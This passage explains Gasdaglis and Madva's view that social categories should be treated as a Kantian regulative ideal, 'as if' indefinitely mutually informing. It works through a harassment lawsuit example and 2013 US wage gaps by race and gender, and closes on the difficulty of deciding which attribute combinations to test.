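Gasdaglis and Madva think it is a mistake to decide in advance whether social categories are inseparable. They imagine 12 Asian-American women who sue over racist sexual harassment. The employer points out that some have Vietnamese heritage and others Chinese, some are working-class and others middle-class, and some are straight and others queer. If categories are inseparable in the strict sense that each alters every other, Gasdaglis and Madva argue, then no two of the women have suffered the same discrimination, so they have no common claim. Even one woman's experiences of discrimination would differ over time, because her class, health and neighbourhood change during her life.

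Gasdaglis and Madva's alternative borrows Immanuel Kant's notion of a regulative ideal, a rule that guides inquiry without predicting what the inquiry will find. For example, a biologist who has identified a group of animals should look for differences within it, but need not assume that there are any. They propose that people should treat social classifications "as if they are indefinitely mutually informing" to reveal and resist injustice. Whether race changes the effect of gender in a particular case is then an empirical question.

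The purpose is an essential part of the rule. A researcher could distinguish American, Australian and Scandinavian forms of whiteness without ever asking whether whiteness benefits men and women differently. This would follow Kant's advice to look for differences, but it would not be intersectional work.

The evidence Gasdaglis and Madva collect shows why it helps to leave the answer open. A researcher who assumed that disadvantages always add up would have wrongly predicted the lowest salary for the gay Black applicant in Pedulla's experiment. American wages in 2013 don't fit simple addition either. With white men's average set at 100, white women earned 78, Black men 75.1 and Black women 64, so the gender gap was 22 points among white workers and 11.1 among Black workers. Gasdaglis and Madva quote the sociologists Emily Greenman and Yu Xie, who concluded from similar data that earnings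 show no "pure" effect of gender or race. That is right if a pure effect must be the same for everybody. But both gaps compare women and men of the same race, so they don't show that the two attributes are inseparable.

The regulative ideal allows separate constraints but makes them provisional. The moving company can start with one judgement about gender and another about race. It then has to ask whether the gender gap in lifting is the same among Black applicants and among disabled ones, and what explains any difference. Gasdaglis and Madva reject simply adding a caveat that the general finding may not hold for smaller groups, because that is how researchers came to overlook those groups. Merging two attributes or adding one interaction term also fails to satisfy the ideal if the analyst fixes the list of attributes at the start and never revisits it.

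It is hard to know when to stop testing combinations of attributes. No company could test them all, and the aim of resisting injustice helps a company choose which to test only if it already has some idea where the injustice lies. Finding no significant interaction between race and gender is not enough reason to stop either, because a small sample can easily miss one.
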